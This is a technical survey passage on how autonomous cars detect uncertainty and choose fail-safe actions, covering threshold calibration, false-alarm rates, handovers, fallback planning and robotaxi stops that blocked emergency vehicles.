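Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, used reinforcement learning to find the threshold. Their policy steered a simulated one-fifth-scale car from camera images. When its uncertainty exceeded the threshold, it handed over to the conventional controller that it had learned from, which had full information about the car's state. The search for the threshold used the cross-entropy method:

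1. The computer draws candidate thresholds from a normal distribution.
2. It simulates a drive with each candidate and introduces something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of obstacle.
3. Each drive earns one point for every time step under the learned policy, plus T points if it succeeds, where T is the number of steps in the task.
4. The computer fits a new normal distribution to the best candidates and repeats the process.

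The points for using the learned policy are necessary because the expert controller generally drives better. Without them, the best threshold would be zero, and the car would immediately hand control to the expert.

The reward also deducts T points for a failed drive, the same as for letting the expert drive the whole way. A crash on a public road is much worse than a trip with the backup system, so a threshold learned from this reward would probably be too high for public roads. In the simulator, the car handed over in time to avoid the obstacle, but Lee and colleagues report that the uncertainty rose far later than would be ideal. Adjusting the threshold can do little to make the handover earlier when the uncertainty score stays at its normal level until the last moment.

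### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration replaces the fitted curve with a count, and the result is a guarantee that holds for any distribution of scores. Suppose engineers have N scores from normal driving and the car then produces a new one. If all N + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score has the same chance of taking any rank from lowest to highest. Let the threshold C be the K-th lowest of the N calibration scores. Then the new score ρ satisfies

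$$P(\rho \le C) \ge \frac{K}{N+1}$$

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, used N = 100 and K = 97, which limits the false alarm rate to 4/101, or about 4%. In their system, SODA-MPC, an ensemble of ten small networks predicts where a pedestrian will walk, and their disagreement is the score. SODA-MPC is not an end-to-end policy. Successive moments of one recording are too similar to be exchangeable, so the team took one random moment from each of 100 recordings of real pedestrians.

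In simulated driving, the trigger fired in 12 of 270 checks on pedestrians who crossed normally, a rate of 4.4%. It also fired in 210 of 230 checks after a pedestrian had suddenly started running at the car. The 20 misses were the first two checks after the change in each of the ten simulations, so the trigger was delayed by about 0.4 seconds. The hit rate of 91% is encouraging, but the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a threshold with a valid 4% limit could still miss every dangerous pedestrian.

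The 4% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. The true false alarm rate varies between sets according to a Beta(4, 97) distribution, and about one set in 20 would give a rate above 7.6%. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

A low false-alarm rate per check can still produce frequent alarms over a whole drive. At ten checks a second, a 4% rate produces 24 false alarms a minute. Contreras and colleagues saw this effect when they applied the method to Trajectron++, a larger prediction network, on recordings of real traffic. They again calibrated for 4% per moment but counted a pedestrian as abnormal if any moment exceeded the threshold. The trigger then flagged 13.9% of 6,230 normal pedestrians.

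Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on the highest score of each complete run, so that the limit applies to runs. *ReAP* (2026) calibrates a failure monitor on successful runs and uses thresholds that change during the run, because scores can be higher in some phases than in others even when nothing is wrong. One version sets a separate threshold for each moment, and another fits a band around the whole curve of scores.

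The same counting argument can limit missed warnings if engineers have examples of failures. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) compares a threshold of this kind with one that balances precision and recall. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, developed a version for a vehicle in motion and tested it on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They define a failure as an error in the estimated position that is too large for the controller to handle. In each calibration run, they record the score at the moment of the first failure. For M recorded failures,

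$$P(\text{missed warning}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{M+1} + D$$

where δ is a tolerance that the engineers choose. D is the total variation distance between failures in calibration and failures in use, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any event. If D is zero, a limit of 5% takes at least 20 recorded failures, and a limit of 1% takes at least 100. This bound doesn't limit false alarms, and a trigger that always fires would satisfy it.

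### When a stop is worth its cost

None of these methods determines how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent a crash. That depends on costs. Let p be the probability of a crash if the car drives on, L the cost of the crash, S the cost of stopping, and h the chance that stopping prevents the crash. Driving on has an expected cost of pL. Stopping costs S for certain, plus (1 − h)pL for the crashes that happen anyway. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

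$$p > \frac{S}{hL}$$

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a stop and stopping would prevent the crash in 90% of cases, the car should stop when p, the probability of a crash if it drives on, exceeds 1/900, or about 0.0011. It should therefore stop even when driving on would be safe 99.8% of the time.

The penalty for stopping, S, has to include the danger that stopping creates. If one stop in 1,000 caused an equally serious rear-end crash, S would double and the threshold would rise to 0.0022.

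Simulation can be used to estimate h. Chahine and colleagues repeated 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of them, or 96.5%. They had selected collisions where the alarm came while braking was still possible, so the figure is too high for alarms in general. They had not yet tested whether braking at other moments would have worked as well. For a late alarm, h may be close to zero, in which case stopping gains almost nothing at any value of p.

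The rule requires a crash probability, p, but an uncertainty score is not a probability. A mutual information of 0.45, for example, does not mean a 45% chance of a crash. Contreras and colleagues point out that the usual measures of ensemble disagreement aren't tied to any explicit probability. Even a score that ranks every dangerous moment above every safe one may not show where p passes 0.0011. To convert scores into probabilities, engineers have to collect many moments with similar scores and count how many led to a crash. If the estimates are calibrated, about one in 1,000 of the moments with an estimated probability of 0.001 ends in a crash. By the 3/N limit from the section on safety probabilities, it takes about 2,700 independent moments without a crash to show that p is below 0.0011 for a range of scores. Engineers need this evidence for each range in which the car would keep driving.

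### Why most alarms are false

As the previous section noted, the rates that Michelmore and colleagues measured (73% hits and 28% false alarms) produce about 380 false alarms for every crash predicted if one window in 1,000 is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after an alarm is then

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.73 \times 0.001}{0.73 \times 0.001 + 0.28 \times 0.999} \approx 0.0026$$

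Only about 0.26% of the alarms are true. For half of them to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 28% to about 0.07% without lowering the hit rate.

Under the cost rule, the car should still stop after an alarm, because the probability of danger, 0.0026, is above the threshold of 0.0011. It would then stop in 28% of all windows. This odd result comes from assuming a very dangerous policy, one that gets into trouble in one window in a thousand. A safer policy needs a trigger with fewer false alarms. If danger were 1,000 times rarer, its probability after an alarm would be 0.0000026, and stopping would be worthwhile only if a crash were about 430,000 times as bad as a stop.

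### Waiting for the alarm to persist

Engineers can remove many false alarms by requiring the score to stay high for several images in a row. If successive images were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce the false alarm rate from 28% to 2.2% and the hit rate from 73% to 39%. The share of alarms that are true would rise from 0.26% to about 1.7%. The actual reduction in false alarms is likely to be smaller, because something that causes one false alarm, such as an odd shadow, is usually still in view in the next image.

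Waiting for the score to stay past the threshold also delays the fail-safe action. Chahine and colleagues required six consecutive steps of 0.05 seconds for some of their distance-based detectors, so these could fire no earlier than 0.25 seconds after the score first crossed the threshold. In the previous section's braking example, a three-second warning at 70 mph left 0.4 seconds to spare, and this rule would use more than half of that.

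Smoothing also delays the alarm. In Xu and Sankar's system, each new smoothed score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the current reading, and the alarm starts when the smoothed score reaches 0.35. If the reading jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, the smoothed score rises to 0.15, 0.26, 0.33 and then 0.38, so the alarm starts on the fourth cycle instead of the first. At ten cycles a second, this is a delay of 0.3 seconds.

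The alarm ends only when the smoothed score falls below 0.25. With a single threshold, a score hovering around 0.35 could make the car switch repeatedly between normal driving and the fail-safe action. The gap between the two thresholds prevents this but also keeps the car in the fail-safe action longer. In the test on ordinary city driving, the second threshold increased the share of time under alarm from 0.3% to 1.4%.

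Xu and Sankar reduced false alarms in that test from nine to two in 5.9 minutes of recordings, or from 1.54 to 0.34 a minute. The improvement came from treating the language model's answer "uncertain" as no evidence of conflict, whereas the earlier version had treated it as half a conflict. Persistence was not responsible, because the earlier version already used smoothing. Nor was the second threshold, because a version without it also had two false alarms.

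In one recording of a real crash, the change delayed the alarm by 1.2 seconds, from 0.1 seconds before the car began to drift to 1.1 seconds after. The old alarm on this recording had the same cause as the nine false alarms, so it may have been early only by luck, but five crash recordings are too few to tell.

A graded response can make it less risky to wait and see whether a high score persists. *Assured autonomy*, a 2025 paper on operations research and autonomous systems, proposes restricting the available actions as soon as a score crosses its limit, switching to a conservative policy if the problem persists, and requiring human approval if the risk stays high. A car could slow slightly at the first high score and brake firmly only if the score stayed high. A brief false alarm would cause only a slight slowdown, and the car would already be slower if the danger was real. However, human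 approval takes too long in an emergency.

### Thresholds outside their calibration domain

All these driving results come from simulators or recordings, and a threshold calibrated on one set of roads may fail on another. Xu and Sankar calibrated theirs on city traffic and then tested it on eight minutes of recorded highway driving. False alarms rose from 0.34 to 7.5 a minute, or one every eight seconds, which would make the system unusable. Their lane detector looked for a yellow centre line, which these highways did not have, and it found the lane in only 4.5% of images. The two false-alarm rates are not strictly comparable, because the system processed the highway recordings at ten images a second and the city recordings at two.

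Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate only if new scores come from the same distribution as the calibration scores. On an unfamiliar but safe road, the rate can take any value, which is a problem for a trigger meant to detect unfamiliar situations.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the calibration to the conditions, assuming that the change in conditions depends on something the car can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial calibration data for the current density, and the method adds a margin for possible differences between this data and reality. In simulations, this kept the vehicle safe under several kinds of change, while calibration on a single fixed dataset led to more safety violations. The guarantee requires a known limit on how far the artificial data can be from reality. If the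 car meets a change that the observed quantity doesn't capture, such as a new type of road marking, the margin may be too small.

### How acting on the trigger changes the data

If engineers calibrate the threshold with the trigger off, it can be wrong once the trigger is on, even on the same roads. The fail-safe actions change which situations the car reaches and how other drivers respond to it.

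Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect in simulations where vehicles react to each other. They calibrated safety margins around each vehicle's predicted position rather than a trigger threshold, but the mechanism is the same. With three vehicles, they set the margins so that the true position should fall outside them at most 10% of the time, but it fell outside 40.4% of the time once the vehicles started using the margins. With two vehicles and a 15% target, the rate was 0.3%. These margins were much too wide, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other completely.

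The remedy is to calibrate repeatedly. The vehicles drive with the current margins, engineers calculate new margins from the data this produces, and the next round uses a blend of old and new. The margins converge if the product of two sensitivities is below 1: how much the margins change when the data change, and how much the data change when the margins change. If the product is 0.5 and the new margins fully replace the old, each round at least halves the remaining error. If the product is above 1, the error may grow.

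After four rounds, which also included retraining the prediction network, the rate in the three-vehicle test was 7.1%, within the target. Without retraining it was 11.0%, and the margins started to change again when the team ran more rounds. Binny and Dixit justify their condition by assuming that the controller responds smoothly, without abrupt switching. A trigger that brakes the car at a fixed threshold switches abruptly, so it is less clear that repeated calibration would converge with such a trigger.

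Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by collecting the calibration data with the fail-safe action already in use. In these runs, a monitor given the true position error starts the action at the right moment. If the environment also stays the same, the distance D in their bound is zero and the limit on missed warnings holds. A simulator always provides the true error, but on a real road engineers would need a separate, more accurate measurement of the car's position. They would also need a definition of failure they could check at every moment, which is harder for an end-to-end policy that outputs only a path.

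## Choosing what the car does when the trigger fires

When the trigger fires, the car has to do something safer than driving on. The main options, from mildest to most severe, are slowing down, handing over to a person, switching to a backup controller, pulling over, and stopping in the lane. All of them take time, so they work only if the warning comes early enough.

### Stopping times and warning times

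By the braking formula given earlier, a car with speed v and braking rate a needs a warning at least v/(2a) seconds before it would reach a stationary hazard at its current speed, plus any delay before it starts braking. The v/(2a) term is half the time the car takes to stop, because its average speed while braking is half its original speed. The table gives figures for fairly firm braking at 4 m/s².

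| | 30 mph | 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 3.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Distance to stop | 22 m | 122 m |
| Warning needed if the car brakes at once | 1.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Warning needed if a person takes 2.72 s to respond | 4.4 s | 6.6 s |

The earliest warning that Grewal and colleagues tested came three seconds before the hazard. At 30 mph, the car could wait 1.3 seconds after that warning before braking and still stop in time, but a person who took 2.72 seconds to respond would reach the hazard at 27 mph. At 70 mph, the warning comes almost a second too late for the car to stop, and even a car that brakes at once reaches the hazard at 34 mph. Braking still helps considerably, because it removes about 77% of the car's kinetic energy.

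The latest uncertainty peak that Michelmore and colleagues recorded came 1.2 seconds before a crash, which would have been too late for a full stop even at 30 mph with no delay before braking.

### Slowing down

Slowing down requires only working brakes and enough room behind the car. Slowing from 30 to 15 mph cuts the stopping distance from 22 metres to less than 6 and gives the policy twice as many images per metre of road. A false alarm delays the car by only a few seconds.

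If the policy is steering the wrong way, however, slowing down only delays the car leaving the road. Slowing down can also keep a car in the path of another vehicle. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes such a case in nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates driving in recorded city traffic. The car approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s while a vehicle from the side waits to cross its path. The policy keeps slowing for the light, the other vehicle starts to move, and the car brakes harder but collides with it. A modified policy speeds up slightly instead, from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s, and passes with 0.53 metres to spare.

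The case undermines the assumption that braking is always the safe default, although speeding up towards a red light would be a dangerous general rule. The other vehicle also followed its recorded path in both runs, so it couldn't react to the car as a real driver might have.

### Handing over to a person

If someone is in the driver's seat and responds in time, they can often handle a situation the policy has never encountered. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on handovers from car to driver. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

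Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeovers with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues treat this gap as a difference between real cars and driving simulators. The drivers may explain part of it, because professional test drivers are probably already watching the road.

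Averages also understate the problem, because a minority of drivers take much longer. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. After the first input, the driver still needs time to avoid the hazard.

The review finds that drivers take over better when the request gives them more time than they need, but worse again when it comes unnecessarily early. They may assume an early request is a false alarm and decide not to respond. That assumption would usually be correct with a trigger that produces hundreds of false alarms for every real danger.

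The car can start braking while it waits for the driver. At 4 m/s², it slows from 30 mph to about 6 mph in 2.72 seconds, so in a city it can do most of the emergency braking itself and leave the driver to decide what to do next. From 70 mph, it would still be going 46 mph after the same time.

A robotaxi has no driver, so its operator relies on remote staff. But when a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance in Austin, Texas, in March 2026, a police officer got in and moved it, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

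### Switching to another controller

A backup controller helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the policy it replaces. Lee, Wang and colleagues, in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, gave a real one-fifth-scale car three Bayesian networks, each able to drive it alone. One network used GPS-based position and speed data, and the other two each used images from their own camera. Twenty times a second, the car drew ten dropout samples from every network and used the output of the network with the lowest total variance. The team decided against averaging the three outputs because of the obstacle problem described earlier.

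To imitate faulty sensors, the team shifted the GPS position off the track or drew grey bars across the images. When each network drove alone, the car crashed promptly in all ten trials. With all three available, the car completed 51 laps without a failure. The GPS network's share of the driving fell from 73% to 23% while the GPS signal was faulty. Only 18 of the 51 laps included faults, though, so at 95% confidence the failure rate on a lap with faults could be as high as 15%.

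On a public road, choosing the least uncertain network could be dangerous. The GPS network usually had the lowest variance because its input was simple, but it received no information about anything on the track. If a pedestrian had stepped out, the camera networks would probably have become less certain, and the car would have used the GPS network's output, even though that network could not detect the pedestrian.

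### Choosing the path that worries the ensemble least

Robust imitative planning, the ensemble method of Filos and colleagues introduced earlier, keeps the same sensors and makes the choice of path more cautious. With the destination included, its worst-case rule chooses

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \left[\min_k \log q(y \mid x, \theta_k) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y)\right]$$

where the second term favours paths that end near the goal 𝒢. The rule needs no trigger, since the car applies it to every decision.

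Filos and colleagues trained their models in one CARLA town and tested them on kinds of road that town lacked. The table shows the share of simulated trips completed without an infraction under each rule.

| How the car rates a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic member of the ensemble | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average of the members | 84% | 98% | 38% |
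| Most pessimistic member | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The two cautious rules, averaging and pessimism, beat the single model on all three kinds of road. The gap between them is too small to show that either is better, given standard errors of 6 to 14 percentage points. The optimistic rule probably did badly on roundabouts because it scores each path by the member that rates it highest, even when that member is wrong.

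Even the pessimistic rule failed on 58% of the roundabout trips. It can only pick the path with the highest minimum rating across the ensemble's members, and none of them had been trained on roundabouts. A single badly trained member can also rule out every good path by rating it low. For such cases, the paper suggests softer rules that use the worst few ratings instead of only the lowest.

The team therefore added a version that can hand planning over to an expert. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before it. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but a single model's likelihood was not. When the variance exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies the path and the ensemble learns from it. Success rates rose with the number of these demonstrations. However, the expert was CARLA's autopilot, which responds immediately,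 whereas an average person needs more than four seconds to take over and stop from 30 mph.

### Training a recovery policy

The car that sped up at the red light was using a method that Guan and Li call recoverability policy editing. The method starts from an existing policy π and sorts driving states into groups. The feasible set contains the states from which π would stay safe indefinitely. The recoverable set contains states from which π would eventually fail, but another sequence of actions could bring the car safely back to the feasible set. In the remaining states, the car is either already unsafe or cannot safely return to the feasible set.

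The edited policy leaves π unchanged and adds a correction δ in recoverable states only:

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

The gate g is 1 in a recoverable state and 0 in a feasible one. To train the correction, the method scores each state by

$$G(s) = \begin{cases}\beta^{\tau} & \text{if the car returns safely after } \tau \text{ steps}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With β = 0.99, a return in 10 steps scores 0.90 and one in 100 steps scores 0.37. Reinforcement learning adjusts the correction to raise this score, so it favours the fastest safe return.

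A second network estimates F, the chance that the original policy would stay safe. It learns from simulated drives. Every state in a run without a failure counts as safe, and every state leading up to a failure counts as unsafe. The gate opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it closes when F rises above 0.9. This trigger predicts failure directly, without measuring uncertainty. In the red-light case, F fell below 0.3 about five seconds before the original policy's collision.

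Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them, and the edited policy stayed safe in 117 of those. However, the edited policy failed in 13 of the 1,464 scenarios that the original policy had handled safely. They describe the result as a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but that figure leaves out the 13 new failures. With them included, the total fell from 244 to 140, a reduction of 43%.

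That is a good result for a method that intervened only 1.2% of the time in the originally safe scenarios. Retraining all the policy's weights with conventional reinforcement learning repaired almost as many failures but made 593 safe scenarios unsafe. Guan and Li also prove that the edited policy avoids collisions as long as every disturbance leaves the car in a feasible or recoverable state. The proof requires knowing exactly which states are feasible and which are recoverable, but the tested system estimated both with neural networks. In 17% of the originally unsafe scenarios, the gate never opened.

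### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

In some states, nothing the car does can prevent a crash. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of backup methods by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), calls these states the inevitable failure set. A car doing 70 mph with a stopped lorry 100 metres ahead is in that set if it can brake at only 4 m/s² and has no room to swerve.

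One common design computes a safety value for the current state and switches to a backup controller while some margin remains. The reliability of that margin depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute it. If neither the normal controller nor the backup accounts for an icy road, the switch may come too late and the backup may then brake too hard. Calculating the safety value exactly also becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, so engineers have to simplify the problem or train a network to approximate the value.

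Sinha and colleagues restrict normal driving so that a safe fallback always remains reachable. At every step, their planner works as follows:

1. It estimates the vehicle's state and allows for the errors that the perception system makes in normal conditions.
2. It computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback may use only measurements that would remain accurate if perception failed.
3. It accepts the fallback only if the vehicle would stay safe throughout and end in a recovery set, whatever the errors and disturbances within their limits. In a recovery set, the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely without its perception system. A drone that has landed in a field is an example.
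4. It makes both plans start with the same action, which the vehicle then carries out.
5. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the vehicle follows the fallback plan it has already stored, because the new estimate of its state may be wrong.

The fourth rule is what keeps the fallback available. Since the first action belongs to both plans, taking it never rules the fallback out.

In one simulation, a drone had to fly across a road where it must not land. It slowed down and kept a landing on the near side possible until it had found a plan for landing on the far side, then crossed. A comparison planner, which looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, crash-landed on the road. These tests used a perfect monitor, so they show the value of the planning but not of any real alarm. The guarantee also holds only if the alarm comes no later than the first excessive error.

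Neither Sinha's drone nor the taxiing aircraft in the same paper had to deal with traffic. A car that followed the same principle would enter a junction only if it could get all the way through, and it would always drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road known to be clear. With 50 metres of clear road and braking at 4 m/s², its top speed would be 20 m/s, or about 45 mph, before any allowance for delay.

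Defining a recovery set is harder for a car than for a drone, because a drone can land in a field and stay there, while a car stopped in a traffic lane depends on other drivers to notice it. An end-to-end policy makes this harder still because it may output only a path, with no estimate of position or obstacles whose error the planner could limit.

### Pulling over and stopping in the lane

Engineers call the stable, usually stopped, state at the end of a fail-safe action a minimal risk condition. Zheng and colleagues define a valid fail-safe policy as one that reaches this condition after some finite number of steps K:

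$$x_k \in X_{safe} \text{ for } 0 \le k \le K, \qquad x_k \in X_{MRC} \text{ for all } k \ge K$$

The car must be safe both while driving to its stopping place and after it stops, and these two requirements often conflict.

A car parked at the roadside is usually safer than one stopped in a traffic lane. But to get there, the car has to find a free space, cross any lanes in between and steer to the kerb, using perception that the trigger has just flagged as unreliable. Planners can check a path to the roadside in advance, but the check usually assumes that other drivers obey the rules. Zheng and colleagues warn that the manoeuvre might cause a collision if they don't.

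Stopping in the lane requires much less of the car. Zheng and colleagues review work on a "blind safe stop" for a vehicle that has lost all external positioning, which uses only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. Those sensors let the car follow a path it has already planned, but they can't detect a person who walks into that path. The stopped car may also be in the way of an approaching driver who isn't expecting it.

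After a collision, pulling over can be the worst choice. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of minimal risk conditions, includes a case from a California hearing in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first. The survey attributes the additional harm to a sudden stop. But a car can drag someone only by moving, so staying where it was would have been safer. A fail-safe action needs a separate rule for when somebody may be under the car.

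### When the stop causes the harm

Tandon and colleagues argue that a stopped car is unlikely to hit anything but may endanger other people. The table lists cases from their survey and from news reports, all on public roads.

| Incident | What the cars did | What set off the stop |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2023 | About ten robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes at the same time and could not move | Not established, but probably a shared fault |
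| Austin, 2024 | Several cars pulled over and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp | Severe weather |
| Austin, March 2026 | One car blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting | Not established |
| Dallas, reported in June 2026 | An empty car blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion | Not established |

The Austin ambulance case is the best documented. Waymo and emergency officials confirmed that a bystander's video showed a Waymo car blocking the ambulance, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The car had been picking up a passenger nearby. Natario's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (2026) reports that it blocked the road for more than a minute and that an ambulance turned around. The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026)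 reports that the delay did not significantly hinder the response to the shooting.

Tandon and colleagues treat this stop as a fallback triggered by uncertainty, and they list perception and planning as the parts that failed. They present no data from the car to support this. The car may have stopped because its software detected the flashing lights and followed a rule to wait, which would not involve epistemic uncertainty.

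The trigger in Dallas is also unclear. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, describes police video of a deputy constable who had to drive the empty car away. The ten cars in San Francisco are unlikely to have become uncertain independently at the same moment, so a lost connection or another shared fault is more plausible. The cars in the Austin storm pulled over as a planned response to bad weather, but they stopped in the wrong places.

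These cases are therefore evidence of what happens after any trigger, not evidence that an uncertainty trigger failed. An uncertainty trigger could, however, make such stops more common. Emergency scenes are rare in training data, so a well-designed epistemic score should rise when the car meets fire engines, hoses and people directing traffic by hand. The car would then stop where a stopped car does the most harm. Robotaxis running the same policy would probably react the same way, so one unfamiliar scene could stop several of them.

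The stopping rule from the previous section suggests a partial remedy. In the example there, which treated every stop as equally bad, the car should stop when the chance of a crash exceeds 0.0011. If blocking an ambulance is 100 times as bad as an ordinary stop, the threshold rises to 0.11 wherever the car would block one. The car should then keep moving slowly at levels of crash risk that would justify stopping on an empty street. To apply this, it needs to know whether it is in front of a fire station, on a ramp or in the path of an ambulance, and a map can provide only the first two.

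Tandon and colleagues recommend that cars be able to understand police gestures and spoken instructions, and that remote staff guide them when they can't. Gesture recognition would help with ordinary traffic control, but it relies on perception in the kind of scene where the trigger has just flagged perception as unreliable. Remote guidance avoids that problem if the connection works and someone answers quickly.

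The number of complaints is modest so far, but regulators have begun to act. The city of Austin had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo cars since July 2024, not all of them blocked roads, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that the US road safety agency NHTSA is pressing developers to stop their cars from impeding emergency services. New rules in Texas require operators to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In both the Austin and Dallas cases, the road cleared only because an officer could get in and drive the car, so a car that stops itself also needs controls that a stranger can use.

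## Measuring what caution costs in completed trips

A trigger could prevent every crash by keeping the car parked, so the number of crashes it prevents means little without the number of trips it keeps the car from completing. In the Oxford obstacle test, a trigger raised the probability of staying safe from 0.00 to 0.90, but a car that brakes and waits for a person is safe even if it doesn't complete its trip.

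Engineers can plot the benefit and the cost together. Let F(c) be the number of failures in a fixed set of test trips when the threshold is c, and let F(∞) be the number when the trigger never fires. The share of failures avoided is

$$A(c) = 1 - \frac{F(c)}{F(\infty)}$$

Each threshold gives one point on a plot of A(c) and the share of trips completed. Lowering the threshold traces a curve from a car that drives as if it had no trigger to one that never starts a trip.

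Some studies replace completed trips with the share of time the car drives autonomously, which is easier to measure on recordings. This changes the shape of the curve, because lowering the threshold reduces the policy's time in control but can at first increase the number of completed trips by preventing crashes that would have ended them.

### An early curve from a small robot car

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, plotted crashes averted against time spent autonomous. Their networks predicted the time to collision from a camera image, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over 100 samples. The robot requested help when

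$$\mu - \beta\sigma < 2 \text{ seconds}$$

If the predicted time is 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.8, the robot keeps driving when β is 1 and stops when β is 2. Raising β therefore has the same effect as lowering a threshold on uncertainty.

The team trained the networks on recordings from a real remote-controlled car in one building and tested them on 29,138 short recorded motions from another building. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted at four levels of autonomy.

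| Warning signal | 50% autonomous | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble with redrawn images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 76.6 | 64.0 |
| Dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Single network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 64.9 | 50.7 |
| Unfamiliarity of the image | 23.6 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 7.6 |

Extra caution prevents fewer additional crashes as the ensemble's autonomy falls. Reducing autonomy from 90% to 80% prevents another 10 percentage points of crashes, while reducing it from 60% to 50% prevents only another 3.4.

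Image unfamiliarity was a worse signal for stopping than chance. A robot that stopped at random 10% of the time would avert about 10% of crashes, but this signal averted 7.6%. McAllister and colleagues explain that an image can be unfamiliar for harmless reasons, such as a different-coloured ceiling.

The curve is optimistic because the team assumed that help always arrives in time to prevent the crash. It also stops far short of what a road car needs, since a car that is autonomous 90% of the time needs help for six minutes in every hour.

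### Seven ways to supervise the same policy

*AutoAgent0*, a more recent paper, compares different supervisors in closed-loop simulation, adding each to the same end-to-end policy, SparseDriveV2, with its weights fixed. The team used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 100 pairs of routes. Each pair has a familiar version and a version with something absent from the policy's training data. The team ran every system once on the 160 routes not used to calibrate the uncertainty monitor.

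The supervisors work as follows:

- **Distance rule:** brakes when the car is too close to another road user.
- **Speed optimiser:** changes the speed along the policy's path.
- **Speed and steering optimiser:** can also leave the policy's path.
- **Uncertainty monitor:** slows and then stops the car when the policy's ratings of its candidate paths are unclear.
- **AESOP:** has a language model choose between driving on and stopping somewhere when the scene looks unusual. The team adapted it from earlier work and also tested a version with a larger set of manoeuvres.
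- **AutoAgent0:** checks each planned path against fixed rules. If every path fails, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, picks a recovery manoeuvre.

| Supervisor | Driving score, familiar | Driving score, unfamiliar | Driving score, average | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Success, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 63.1 | 66.7 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 63.8% |
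| Distance rule | 73.5 | 65.5 | 69.5 | 66.2% | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Speed optimiser | 69.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 55.0% | 42.5% | 48.8% |
| Speed and steering optimiser | 65.2 | 60.1 | 62.7 | 65.0% | 47.5% | 56.3% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 74.5 | 60.7 | 67.6 | 60.0% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| AESOP | 56.3 | 45.7 | 51.0 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 48.8% |
| AESOP with more manoeuvres | 67.3 | 57.8 | 62.6 | 62.5% | 60.0% | 61.3% |
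| AutoAgent0 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 82.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% |

The uncertainty monitor barely changed the average driving score (67.6 with it, 66.7 without), but it cut the success rate from 63.8% to 46.3%, or from 102 of the 160 routes to 74. A drop this large is very unlikely to be chance, even with one run per route. On unfamiliar routes, where a warning should be most useful, success fell from 52.5% to 32.5%.

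Fail2Drive's routes are short and built around difficult situations, so they contain far more reasons to stop than an ordinary drive does. These rates therefore do not mean that half of all real trips would fail.

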